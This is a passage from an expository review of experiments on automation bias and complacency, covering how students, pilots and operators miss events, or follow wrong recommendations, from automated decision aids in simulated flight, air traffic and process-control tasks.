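The average preference was 0.01, which is effectively none. When the two sources differed in accuracy, most students chose the more accurate one, whichever it was. When the sources were equally accurate, students leaned very slightly towards the computer, but the difference was indistinguishable from chance. The distance to the airport made no difference.

An average of zero can come from two groups with opposite biases, and two scores were in fact common, −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka took this as a sign that some people systematically prefer computers and others prefer gauges. However, the study's design suggests that the two groups may have differed only when the computer and the gauges were equally accurate, as they were in six of the 18 choices. In the other 12, the computer was more accurate half the time and the gauges the other half, so a student who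 always picked the more accurate source would score zero on those. If the same student also chose the computer in all six ties, the average over 18 choices would be 6 ÷ 18 = 0.33. Choosing the gauges in all six would give −0.33.

The other two studies tested whether people simply prefer acting to doing nothing. In the flight task, the aid always recommended an action, while the gauges often indicated that none was needed. Some students might therefore have pressed the button because they felt they ought to act, without especially trusting the computer.

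In the car study, 69 students imagined driving home late at night. For half, the car's computer warned that the engine was overheating and told them to stop, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed the problem and the computer detected none. The average score was −0.01, so there was again no general preference for the computer. But students tended to follow whichever source indicated that they should stop, sometimes even when it was the less accurate one. This tendency appeared in a safe neighbourhood but not when stopping meant getting out in a dangerous one.

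The nuclear study put 61 students in charge of a reactor whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the core was overheating. Students sided with the computer about 68% of the time when it indicated a shutdown, and with the gauges about 69% of the time when they did. The preference for a shutdown was stronger if an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. This may be rational, because a needless power cut is a much smaller loss than a release of radioactive material, so a sensible operator might shut down on fairly weak evidence. Skitka treats choosing the less accurate source as a bias, but the best choice also depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

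Skitka concludes from the three studies that commission errors in the flight task happened mainly because students failed to look at the gauges. The argument has some force because the gauges were always right and the students knew it. Anyone who followed the more accurate source, as most people did in the airliner story, would have rejected every wrong instruction they checked. The preference for action could also have led some students to obey a false alarm after seeing a normal gauge, but it can't explain why a student would press the wrong button when the gauges called for a different one.

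A bigger difficulty is that reading a story is very different from flying the simulator. The students in the scenario studies had no joystick and no ten-second limit, and every question reminded them how accurate each source was. A person who has half a second to glance at a gauge may discount the reading or fail to take it in. The word "Verify" next to each instruction made no measurable difference in the follow-up, which suggests that forgetting to look was not the only problem. The scenario studies make a general preference for computers unlikely, but they provide only indirect evidence of what happened in the flight task.

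Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) report in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that earlier work by Skitka's group found that a belief in the superior judgement of computers strongly predicted whether people would follow a recommendation contradicted by plainly visible information. The relationship was much weaker when the information took effort to find, presumably because vigilance then mattered more. So even if people on average treat the two sources alike, some may trust a computer over evidence they have seen.

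The distinction affects how one judges the person who erred. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when someone follows an aid without consulting evidence within easy reach, which they liken to negligence. They call it strong automation bias when someone knows of the contrary evidence and follows the aid anyway, which they regard as an unjustified surrender of one's own judgement. The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. Skitka found the scenario results encouraging, reasoning that designers can make gauges more noticeable but would struggle to change how people weigh what they see.

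### Airline pilots in simulators

The students were novices, and nobody could get hurt. A 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots, who train for engine fires and might be expected to check more carefully. They flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have computer screens in place of most dials. In one part of the study, described by Aviation Today, pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While the pilots prepared for the flights, the researchers reminded them that five indicators besides the alerting system could show an engine fire. The alerting system then gave a false fire warning.

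Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that a message from the alerting system was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

As with the students' commission errors, there is no unaided rate to subtract. The pilots' questionnaire answers partly substitute for one, since by the standard they endorsed, shutting down the engine on the message alone was a mistake. But answering a questionnaire is much calmer than facing a fire warning in a cockpit, and a pilot who believes an engine may be burning has an understandable reason not to spend long on checks.

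The contradiction may come partly from what the pilots thought they had seen. Mosier and colleagues report that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" cues that would be expected with an event but had not been present. A pilot who sincerely remembers other signs of fire can shut down the engine and still believe that a message alone is not enough reason to do so. It isn't clear whether the pilots misperceived their instruments at the time or filled in the missing details later. Misperception would be a third explanation for commission errors, alongside not looking at the instruments and not believing them. Either way, even an honest pilot may be wrong about which instruments confirmed an alert, so accident investigators should treat such accounts with care.

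Jovchevski and colleagues note that experienced pilots in the same study were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. The researchers also tried to make pilots more careful by holding them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect.

An older simulator study, on checklists, did include crews without the automation. Pilots use checklists to make sure they complete every step of a procedure. In *Electronic checklists*, Degani and Palmer (1991) describe two computerised versions that NASA built into a flight simulator. One required the crew to acknowledge each item as they completed it. The other sensed the state of the aircraft and marked items as complete without acknowledgement. Twelve crews from a major airline flew a routine trip of four short flights, using one of these versions or a paper checklist.

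In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) examined how crews using the three kinds of checklist handled a possible engine shutdown. Aviation Today reported that 25% of crews with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of those with the automatic version. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the same percentages and describe the shutdown as an error that crews made because the automated checklist wrongly advised them to turn off an engine that was not on fire.

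Later writers have often used this large difference to introduce automation bias, but it may rest on very few crews. If the 1992 paper reports on the same twelve crews, and the researchers divided them equally among the three checklists, 25% is one crew out of four and 75% is three. With groups that small, a difference at least as large would arise by chance about half the time. The result agrees with the later experiments, but with so few crews it would be weak evidence by itself.

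The 1992 study also compared crews who followed a checklist with crews who did the procedure from memory. Mosier, Palmer and Degani concluded that both memorised procedures and automatic checklists can discourage crews from gathering information, and may lead to dangerous errors. Crews acting from memory use no computer, but like crews with an automatic checklist, they can finish the procedure without stopping to look at the engine instruments. This suggests that some of what researchers call automation bias could occur with any shortcut that makes looking seem unnecessary.

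## Experiments on events that the aid fails to announce

In Skitka's flight task, students with the aid missed many of the events it failed to announce, probably because they weren't watching the gauges. Experiments that vary the amount of other work or track people's eyes help explain why this happens. They also include cases in which the aid's failure to announce an event did little harm.

### Two missed conflicts in two hours

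In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), 40 students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each labelled with its altitude, moved along two flight paths. The students had to compare the labels constantly to find any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. Half worked without an aid. The other half had an aid that displayed a message when it found such a pair, and the researchers told them it would probably miss a few.

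The aid announced 22 of the 24 pairs. It missed one about 15 minutes into the session and another near the end. Both groups saw the same traffic, so the unaided group provides a baseline for the two missed pairs.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find the first unannounced pair | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| Average time to find the last unannounced pair | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds |
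| Unannounced pairs found, out of 40 | 35 | 36 |

The aid doubled the time that students took to find the first pair it missed, but it made almost no difference to how many missed pairs they found. The difference in time nearly disappeared by the end of the session, mainly because students without the aid became slower. Their average time to find a pair rose from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 seconds in the second. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted that the difference would grow as students came to depend more on the aid. Students with the aid took 6.6 seconds to locate a pair that it had announced, so over the whole session the aid saved far more time than it added.

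This is the most reassuring result in the early literature, but with only 20 students in each group, the study could have failed to detect a rise of 20 percentage points in the true miss rate. All of the missed pairs came in the last half-hour, when five students with the aid and four without it failed to find the pair.

The task also gave the students a reason to keep looking at the raw data. Three Xs occasionally replaced the altitude on a label, and the students had to report this too. The aid never announced the Xs, so students who had it still needed to scan the labels. An attendant whose computer covers every gauge has no such reason. Thackray and Touchstone suggested another explanation, that the students stayed attentive because they took their role as a backup to the computer seriously. The two groups reported similar effort and attentiveness.

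### Three tasks at once

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Participants in a flight simulation did three tasks at once. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, and watched four gauges for malfunctions. Software did most of the gauge monitoring for them.

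*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on the work, describes the procedure for the 24 adults who did all three tasks. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, in which a pointer moved away from its normal position. When the software detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the malfunction disappeared on its own. Unlike a monitoring aid, the software also fixed the malfunctions it detected, but when it missed one, the participant was in the same position as an attendant whose computer has given no alert.

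The software's reliability was constant for one group. For half of this group, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) in every block, and for the other half it caught nine (56%). For a second group, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes, so the average was about 72% in both groups. The researchers predicted that people in the first group would form a fixed opinion of the software early on and stop questioning it, an idea they took from the psychologist Ellen Langer.

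In the first ten minutes, the groups did not differ significantly in how many of the software's misses they caught, which is unsurprising because the software's reliability had not yet changed for anyone. They differed in every block after that. After the fourth block, the varying-reliability group was catching more than 80% of the misses, while the constant-reliability group still caught few. For the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment, the researchers switched the software off, leaving participants to find all 16 malfunctions in each block. The constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

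The groups did not differ significantly in tracking or fuel management, so the better-performing group did not do better by neglecting its other work. If the constant-reliability group gained nothing on those tasks by ignoring the gauges, it is harder to argue that its rare checking was a sensible use of limited time, although the groups were so small that a modest gain might have gone undetected.

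The comparison with manual monitoring is less informative. All participants first practised the three tasks by hand for ten minutes, and both groups detected a high share of malfunctions. During practice, the researchers told them to give the three tasks equal attention. Once the software was on, participants were to focus on tracking and fuel while still catching anything it missed. No group monitored the gauges by hand for the full two hours, so it isn't possible to say how much of the later decline came from the software and how much from the new instructions or fatigue. These problems don't affect the comparison between constant and varying reliability, because both groups had the same instructions and sessions of the same length. However, that comparison measures the effect of constant reliability, not the effect of having an aid at all.

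When the software's reliability stayed constant, participants whose software caught 56% of malfunctions did no better than those whose software caught 87.5%. This is difficult to explain. By the time the researchers switched it off, the worse version had missed 70 malfunctions and the better one 20, and it seems odd that anyone would keep depending on software that missed seven every ten minutes. Perhaps participants didn't realise how bad it was, since a malfunction that they overlooked disappeared after ten seconds. They may also have been following the instruction to concentrate on the other tasks. With only a few people in each subgroup, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a real difference.

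When Parasuraman and colleagues made monitoring the gauges the only task in a second experiment, participants detected the events that the software missed very efficiently, and whether its reliability was constant no longer affected detection. The two experiments had 40 participants in total.

### The attention model

Parasuraman and Manzey focus on findings like these in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Their explanation begins with competition for attention. A person who is steering, managing fuel and watching gauges cannot do all three continuously, and tends to neglect the task that the aid already covers.

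Another experiment in the 1992 report provides direct evidence that such tasks compete. Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time. When software took over the tracking or fuel task, participants responded faster to malfunctions on the gauges and probably detected slightly more of them. The improvement in detection faded with practice, which suggests that the tasks compete less as people get better at them.

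Correct operation then strengthens reliance. Each time a person doesn't check the gauges and nothing bad happens, skipping the check seems a little safer. This can happen even when the aid has missed something, if the person never finds out. The person then checks less often, so when the aid eventually fails, the failure is likely to fall between checks. If the person notices a failure, they should trust the aid less and check more often.

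Some simple arithmetic shows how much the last step depends on the length of the event. Suppose a person checks every T seconds, an event lasts W seconds, and any check during the event reveals it. If T is longer than W, the person misses

share of events missed = 1 − W ÷ T

Events in the three-task experiment lasted ten seconds, so a person who checked every 12.5 seconds would miss 20% of them, and one who checked every 40 seconds would miss 75%. Thackray and Touchstone left each pair of aircraft at the same altitude for up to 90 seconds, so a person who checked every 40 seconds would find every pair, after an average delay of 20 seconds. The same habit could therefore cause many misses in one experiment and only a short delay in the other, which may partly explain why the two studies seem to disagree.

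How long a person has to notice an event also matters outside the laboratory. If the pressure in a boiler stays high until somebody deals with it, an operator who rarely checks it will respond late. People have far less chance to recover from not looking when an aircraft crosses a radar screen only once, or when a tumour is in an image that the radiologist will not open again.

### Where people look

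Eye tracking can test whether people check less as an aid becomes more reliable. In *The effects of information and action automation*, Avril, Navarro and Cegarra (2019) found that participants looked at an automated task less when the information it gave was highly reliable, but their ratings of workload did not depend on reliability.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search the ground for camouflaged targets and watch gauges for system failures. Some pilots had no aid. The others had an auditory alert that never failed, one that missed three of the ten system failures and gave one false alarm, or one that erred mostly by giving false alarms. Pilots with an alert knew whether it was perfect and, if it wasn't, which kind of mistake to expect.

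| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid that missed 3 of 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the gauges, quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 18.6% |
| Camouflaged targets found, quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 61% |
| System failures detected, quiet periods | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| System failures detected, busy periods | 92% | 100% | 58% |
| Average response time, busy periods | 11.5 seconds | 4.8 seconds | 14.8 seconds |

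Pilots with the perfect aid looked at the gauges less than half as much as pilots without one, as the model predicts. But pilots whose aid missed failures looked at them more than pilots with no aid. They may have found fewer camouflaged targets as a result, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. So an aid doesn't necessarily make people look less. These pilots adjusted to what they knew about the aid, and may even have overreacted.

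Despite the extra looking, they detected 58% of system failures while inspecting a target through the drone's camera, compared with 92% for pilots without an aid. The 58% covers both announced and unannounced failures, so it isn't a rate of omission errors. But when their alert did sound, these pilots looked at the gauges within four seconds on average, about as quickly as those with the perfect aid. Most of the shortfall in detection therefore probably came from failures that the aid did not announce.

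### Looking without noticing

Wickens and colleagues observed that the additional attention to the gauges did not improve detection. The gaze figures come only from quiet periods, when every group detected every failure. The misses happened in busy periods, so the pilots may have been looking through the camera at the time, rather than looking at the gauges and failing to see the problem.

Thackray and Touchstone's results are better evidence that looking is not always enough. Their students reported the Xs equally quickly with and without the aid, so both groups must have been scanning the labels about as often as each other. Yet the students with the aid took twice as long to find the first pair of aircraft that it missed. A glance is enough to notice three Xs, but finding a pair requires comparing altitudes. The students with the aid seem to have kept looking at the labels but compared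 altitudes less.

If that is correct, the attention model has to cover mental effort as well as eye movements, and a researcher who counts glances could overestimate how much people verify. When the software leaves a tumour unmarked, for example, a radiologist might look at it without considering whether it is a tumour.

### Whether the harm requires heavy multitasking

In the experiments above, people were more likely to overlook events the aid missed when they had other work to do. Participants in the 1993 experiments caught these events efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, and the student pilots missed failures only when they were busy.

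But heavy multitasking does not seem to be necessary. Thackray and Touchstone's students had only one display to watch, and the aid still delayed their response to the first event it missed. Experiments on electronic prescribing, which a later section covers, have also found omission errors among people with only one task. The effort needed to judge an event without the aid may matter as much as the number of tasks. A pointer outside its normal range is easy to recognise, so people with nothing else to do will probably see it. Comparing sixteen altitudes takes sustained effort, and people might leave that to an aid even when they have time to do it themselves.

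### Practice, expertise and recovery after a failure

According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. The attention model suggests that practice might fail because working with a reliable aid also teaches people that checks are unnecessary. Skill at the other tasks should free some attention for the gauges, but people may see no reason to use it there. Mosier and colleagues' study of airline pilots is consistent with this, as the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

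The evidence on recovery after a first failure is mixed. All 20 of Thackray and Touchstone's students with the aid found the first pair that it missed, so they all knew from experience that it could fail. By the end of the session they were nearly as fast as the students without it, but this was partly because the students without it had slowed down. The aided students' own time had improved only slightly, from 28.2 to 26.0 seconds. Seeing the aid fail may have made them more careful, or the aid may have spared them some of the fatigue that affected the others.

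The constant-reliability group in the three-task experiment did not recover despite repeated failures, and improved only partly even after the software stopped working altogether. But the student pilots whose aid missed failures watched the gauges closely. An important difference may be whether people found out about their mistakes. If a pilot overlooked a system failure for 30 seconds, the screen flashed bright red and an alarm sounded. In the three-task experiment, the pointer just returned to normal after a missed failure. This explanation remains a guess, because none of these studies varied such feedback separately and the pilots had also been warned about what their aid would miss. It fits the model, in which only a failure that the person notices can restore checking.

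### How far the results apply to real systems

The 1993 findings have been very influential for experiments with 40 participants, so it would be useful to know how well they hold up when other researchers repeat the work. Replication is uncommon in this field. *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)* (2025) reports that only 8.59% of the studies it coded from the journal *Human Factors* had replication as a stated aim. About three-quarters of those replications came from teams that included an author of the original work.

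At least one related finding has failed to replicate. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2021 attempt by Lee and colleagues to repeat an experiment that Muir and Moray published in 1996 on people's trust in an automated pasteurising plant and their decisions to intervene by hand. The new data did not match the original pattern. This weakens one source of evidence about how trust develops, and so is relevant to the part of the model in which correct operation strengthens reliance. It doesn't contradict the eye-tracking results, which are based on where people looked rather than what they said about trust.

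Another difficulty is that the aids failed often. In the three-task experiment, the software missed 12 malfunctions an hour at its better level and 42 an hour at its worse one. Skitka's aid left about five events an hour unannounced, and Thackray and Touchstone's missed one an hour. A control room would probably soon stop using an aid that missed events this often. Frequent misses should lead people to check more, so these experiments may underestimate how badly people respond when an aid that has worked for years fails. But they may also overestimate the problem, because a student in a laboratory has less to lose by ignoring a gauge than a controller who could cause a collision by overlooking a conflict.

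The rarer the aid's failures are in a laboratory experiment, the less data each participant provides about them. If the aid misses only one event, each participant provides only one result. A researcher would then need about 80 people with the aid and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the miss rate from 20% to 40%. Thackray and Touchstone had 20 in each group. They thought a definite answer might require long field studies in which researchers introduce occasional failures into real or highly realistic work.

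Such studies would also need to cover aids that get worse over time. In the experiments above, the software either missed events the researchers had chosen or stopped working altogether. Tan et al. describe a different problem, in which a system becomes less reliable without any sign of the change. The operator then has to infer the decline from a few scattered errors while doing other work.

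## Experiments on wrong recommendations that people could have checked

When an aid gives no alert, the person has no particular reason to look at the raw data at that moment. A wrong recommendation comes with an alert that draws the person's attention to the problem, and the person may need only a glance or a click to see the evidence against the recommendation. Skitka's students often followed wrong instructions anyway, but it was unclear whether they had not looked at the gauges or had looked and believed the computer instead. A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology made it possible to tell by hiding the raw data behind mouse clicks and logging every click.

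### A space capsule with hidden readings

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports experiments that used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. The system normally keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their limits automatically. Occasionally a valve leaks, blocks or sticks open, or a sensor fails. A master alarm then comes on, and the operator has to work out which of nine faults has occurred and pick the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the repair was the wrong one, the alarm stays red and the operator has to keep looking for the fault.

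The evidence consists of tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values. Each stays blank until the operator clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds. The researchers worked out in advance which readings an operator must open to confirm each fault. The simplest faults require two readings, and faults of medium complexity require three or four. The most complex require two readings plus two adjustments to the system, because two possible faults look the same until the operator intervenes. Meanwhile, the operator has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

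Fifty-six engineering students took part in four groups of 14. One group had no aid, and the other three had an aid that gave a diagnosis with each alarm. In the first of these three groups, the aid gave only the diagnosis. In the second, it also listed the actions to take, and in the third, it carried them out once the student confirmed the diagnosis. All the students had learned to diagnose the faults themselves in a 4.5-hour session and had passed a test. The researchers told the aided groups that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnosis before ordering a repair.

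The aided students used the aid for three 40-minute blocks, in which it correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row. They chose the right repair first time for nearly all of these faults, compared with 91% for the group without the aid, and they were also faster. The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis for the 19th fault.

Of the 42 aided students, 18 (43%) ordered the wrong repair. The share was 43% with the bare diagnosis, 50% with the list of actions and 36% with the aid that carried out the actions. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Most studies of commission errors lack such a baseline. At the unaided rate, about three of the 42 would have made a mistake, so the aid probably accounts for about 15 of the 18 errors. One mistake among 14 people gives an imprecise estimate of the unaided rate, but if the aid had no effect, a gap this wide would arise by chance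 only about one time in 50.

The aid still reduced errors overall. It raised students' accuracy by about 9 percentage points on the faults it diagnosed correctly and lowered it by about 36 points on the one it got wrong. The break-even reliability is therefore 36 ÷ (36 + 9), or 80%, and this aid was right on 18 of the 19 faults. Over all 19, students made an average of about 1.7 wrong diagnoses without the aid and 0.4 with it. Skitka's flight task also gave a break-even figure of 80%, but the match means little because the loss here comes from a single fault.

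### Eleven of the eighteen had opened every reading

Most people in the aided groups kept checking. While the aid was working properly, they opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average, and this share did not fall over the three blocks. They gradually opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, which is a sensible way to save effort.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had not opened all the readings they needed to refute it. The other 11 had opened all of them and still ordered the wrong repair. A supervisor who audited the click log would have concluded that these 11 had verified the diagnosis properly.

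The log also recorded how long each student spent on each reading. Students who caught the error slowed down sharply when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who followed the aid spent about as long on each reading as they had when it was right. The two groups had taken equally long in the earlier blocks, so the students who caught the error were not just slower readers.

Manzey and colleagues infer that the students who slowed down had noticed the conflict and stopped to think about it. That makes the extra time more a sign of detection than a cause of it, so telling people to look for longer might not help. They argue that someone who noticed the conflict but trusted the aid anyway would probably have hesitated too. The students who erred did not hesitate, so they had probably never taken in the conflict. The researchers call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and compare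 it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. They cite similar behaviour in a simulator study, where pilots looked at the indicator showing their flight computer's current mode and still got the mode wrong.

Three other explanations fit the data less well. The students had not lost the ability to diagnose faults. When the researchers switched the aid off for the last block, the aided groups were as accurate as they had been before using it, and quicker. Overload is also unlikely, because the aided students rated their workload lower with the aid than without it. The fault cannot have been especially obscure, since 13 of 14 unaided students identified it.

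Another possibility is that confirming a diagnosis is a different task from making one. An unaided student has to read the flow meter with some care, because the value decides which repair to choose. An aided student already has an answer, and after 18 successful confirmations may be clicking out of routine rather than to find out whether the diagnosis is right. That would explain why students who followed the instruction to check gained so little from it.

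### Not checking, discounting, and looking without taking in

These results suggest that people can follow a wrong recommendation without checking it, after checking it and discounting what they find, or after looking at the contradictory evidence without taking it in. The click log shows who did not check, but it cannot reliably separate the other two groups, so Manzey's team had to ask people what they had seen.

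In a second experiment, 88 other students used the version of the aid that carried out repairs. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

Of the 88 students, 11 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all of the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. The remaining student knew all of the contradictory readings but accepted the diagnosis anyway, and he could give no clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all of the necessary readings.

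Three of the four students who had looked without taking in the evidence reported that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. This looks like more than a lapse of attention, because students who had simply not registered the value should have been unsure of it or guessed in various directions. They seem to have based their answer on the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues considered confirmation bias an unlikely explanation for the errors in their first experiment, but this detail suggests that expectation played some part. The mistake also resembles that of the airline pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire that had never appeared.

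The students answered after making their decision, so some may have seen the low flow, forgotten it and then inferred the flow from the diagnosis they had just accepted. Asking before the decision would avoid this, but the question would prompt people to look harder.

An older experiment with the same kind of simulation gave a different mix of errors. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey analysed results from 23 students, 74% of whom followed a wrong diagnosis. About 80% of those students had not opened all the readings they needed.

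| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had not opened every necessary reading | Of these, had opened every necessary reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 74% of 23 | about 80% | about 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 (43%) | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 6 | 5 |

The difference is probably due to how much people checked. Bahner's students opened on average only 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis. Those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had been opening 89%, and those who followed it 49%. In a group that checks so little, skipped checks will cause most of the errors. Fewer people make the mistake where nearly everyone checks, as in Manzey's experiments, and a larger share of the remaining errors comes from looking at the information without taking it in. If this is right, persuading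 people to check more would reduce commission errors but would not prevent the ones made by people who check and still miss the problem. The numbers are small, though, and the experiments also differed in their training and in how they defined a complete check.

Bahner's experiment had no group without the aid, so some of the 74% might have misdiagnosed the fault unaided. The figure is still surprising, because most of the students had already seen the aid fail. It had given no alarm for two faults earlier in the session, and about 80% of the students caught the second one themselves. Bahner and colleagues concluded that people treat an aid's alarms and its diagnoses as separate functions, so doubting the alarms does not make them doubt the diagnoses. They also found that students who made omission errors were no more likely than others to make commission errors, although with 23 people they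 could have detected only a strong link.

According to Manzey and colleagues, as few as 21% of students followed a wrong diagnosis in another of the group's experiments. The rate of commission errors varies too widely, even within one laboratory and essentially one task, to be summarized by a single figure.

Discounting seems to be rare in these experiments. That agrees with Skitka's scenario studies, in which students who saw both sources mostly sided with the more accurate one. But the readings in the simulation always contradicted the wrong diagnosis unequivocally, so a student who read a flow meter properly had little room for doubt. A radiologist looking at a faint shadow has more room for doubt, and may well have reason to give some weight to software that disagrees. The simulation was therefore a poor place to look for discounting, which may not be as rare in work with ambiguous evidence.

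### What experience changes

The second experiment also tested how people's past experience with an aid affects their errors. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, starts from the same idea as the attention model, that correct diagnoses make people check less and failures make them check more. The researchers therefore had the final wrong diagnosis come after either five or 20 correct ones, and for half of the students the aid also gave a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session.

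| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 followed it | 3 of 22 |
| Earlier failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing the aid fail once reduced the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis from 20% to 4.5%. A longer run of correct diagnoses made no detectable difference, and among students who had seen no failure, those with the longer run made, if anything, fewer errors. This is some evidence against the idea that people become steadily more careless as an aid keeps working. However, the longest run lasted two hours, and an operator in a real plant may see an aid work correctly for years.

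Students' ratings of trust fell sharply after the early failure, then rose gradually over about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking did not decline as trust rose. Over the whole session, they opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure. Surveying operators' trust in an aid could therefore give an organisation a misleading idea of how carefully they were checking it.

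There were only 11 errors in total, too few to tell whether the early failure worked by preventing skipped checks or by making students read more attentively. The students did not take measurably longer over each diagnosis, which slightly favours the first explanation.

### Whether an instruction does more harm than a diagnosis

All three aids in Manzey's first experiment gave the same wrong diagnosis, but only two also dealt with what the student should do. Many designers would expect this difference to matter, because a person who receives only a diagnosis still has to choose a response and may notice while doing so that something doesn't fit.

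A flight simulator experiment supports this idea. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tailplane can both cause a stall, but the recoveries are roughly opposite, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make matters worse. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches each, most of them with icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended what to do. The simulator reproduced the shaking that each kind of icing causes, so pilots with an aid could check it against what they felt.

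Pilots did better with either display than with no aid when the display was right, but worse when it was wrong. Wrong information did more harm with the command display, and still more when the pilots were unfamiliar with the icing condition. Sarter and Schroeder therefore suggest that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Pilots without an aid stalled in 30% of cases. Pilots with an aid stalled in 18% of cases when its information was accurate and 89% when it was not. Accurate information thus lowered the stall rate by 12 points and inaccurate information raised it by 59, so the aid would have to be accurate more than 83% of the time (59 ÷ (59 + 12)) to reduce stalls overall. It was accurate only 70% of the time. If that figure applies to the same encounters as the stall rates, pilots with an aid would have stalled in about 39% of cases.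 The aid therefore appears to have increased errors overall, whereas in Skitka's and Manzey's experiments it reduced them. The pilots' physical evidence was also harder to use than a gauge, since they had to interpret a vibration while trying to control an aircraft close to a stall.

Manzey and colleagues describe a similar result from Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, who tested decisions in a simulated military command task. One aid only organised the relevant information, and three others gave increasing amounts of help with the decision itself. All four improved decisions when they were accurate, but when the aids were inaccurate, people made worse decisions than with no support. The drop was largest with an aid that recommended a specific best option.

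In Manzey's own experiment, the type of aid made no clear difference, and the smallest share of students followed the wrong diagnosis when they used the most automated version. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 30 percentage points. The type of aid may also have mattered little because each fault has its own repair on the menu, so a student who accepts the diagnosis knows which repair to order even if the aid doesn't name it. A pilot who is told that there is ice on the tailplane still has to remember what to do about it and then do it, which leaves more time to notice the shaking.

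Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled experiments on this question in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They found that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails, and that this harm is most likely to appear when an aid goes from analysing information to selecting actions. This supports Sarter and Schroeder's preference, but many diagnoses leave only one sensible action. In those cases, withholding the instruction would slow the user down and probably not make anyone safer.

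### Missing advice and wrong advice

An aid can also fail by giving no advice. To find out whether this is worse than giving wrong advice, researchers need people to be equally surprised by both, since someone who expects an aid to drop out occasionally will cope better when it does. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* that earlier comparisons had not separated the type of failure from how much people expected it. In their experiment, participants in a process-control simulation worked through several trials with an aid that was always right. Then the aid unexpectedly gave either no advice or wrong advice. A control group never had an aid.

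Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of people's diagnoses much more than missing advice did. When the advice was missing, people took longer to reach a diagnosis and were somewhat less accurate. Wickens and colleagues attribute the effect of wrong advice to automation bias and the smaller effect of missing advice to complacency.

The Berlin experiments suggest how the difference could arise. A person who knows there is a fault but receives no advice has to read the raw data to reach a diagnosis, as the unaided students did when 13 of 14 found the right answer. A person given wrong advice can stop before reading the data that far, or look through the readings only for agreement with the advice. Skitka's results are consistent with this, because students erred more often after a wrong instruction than when the aid gave none.

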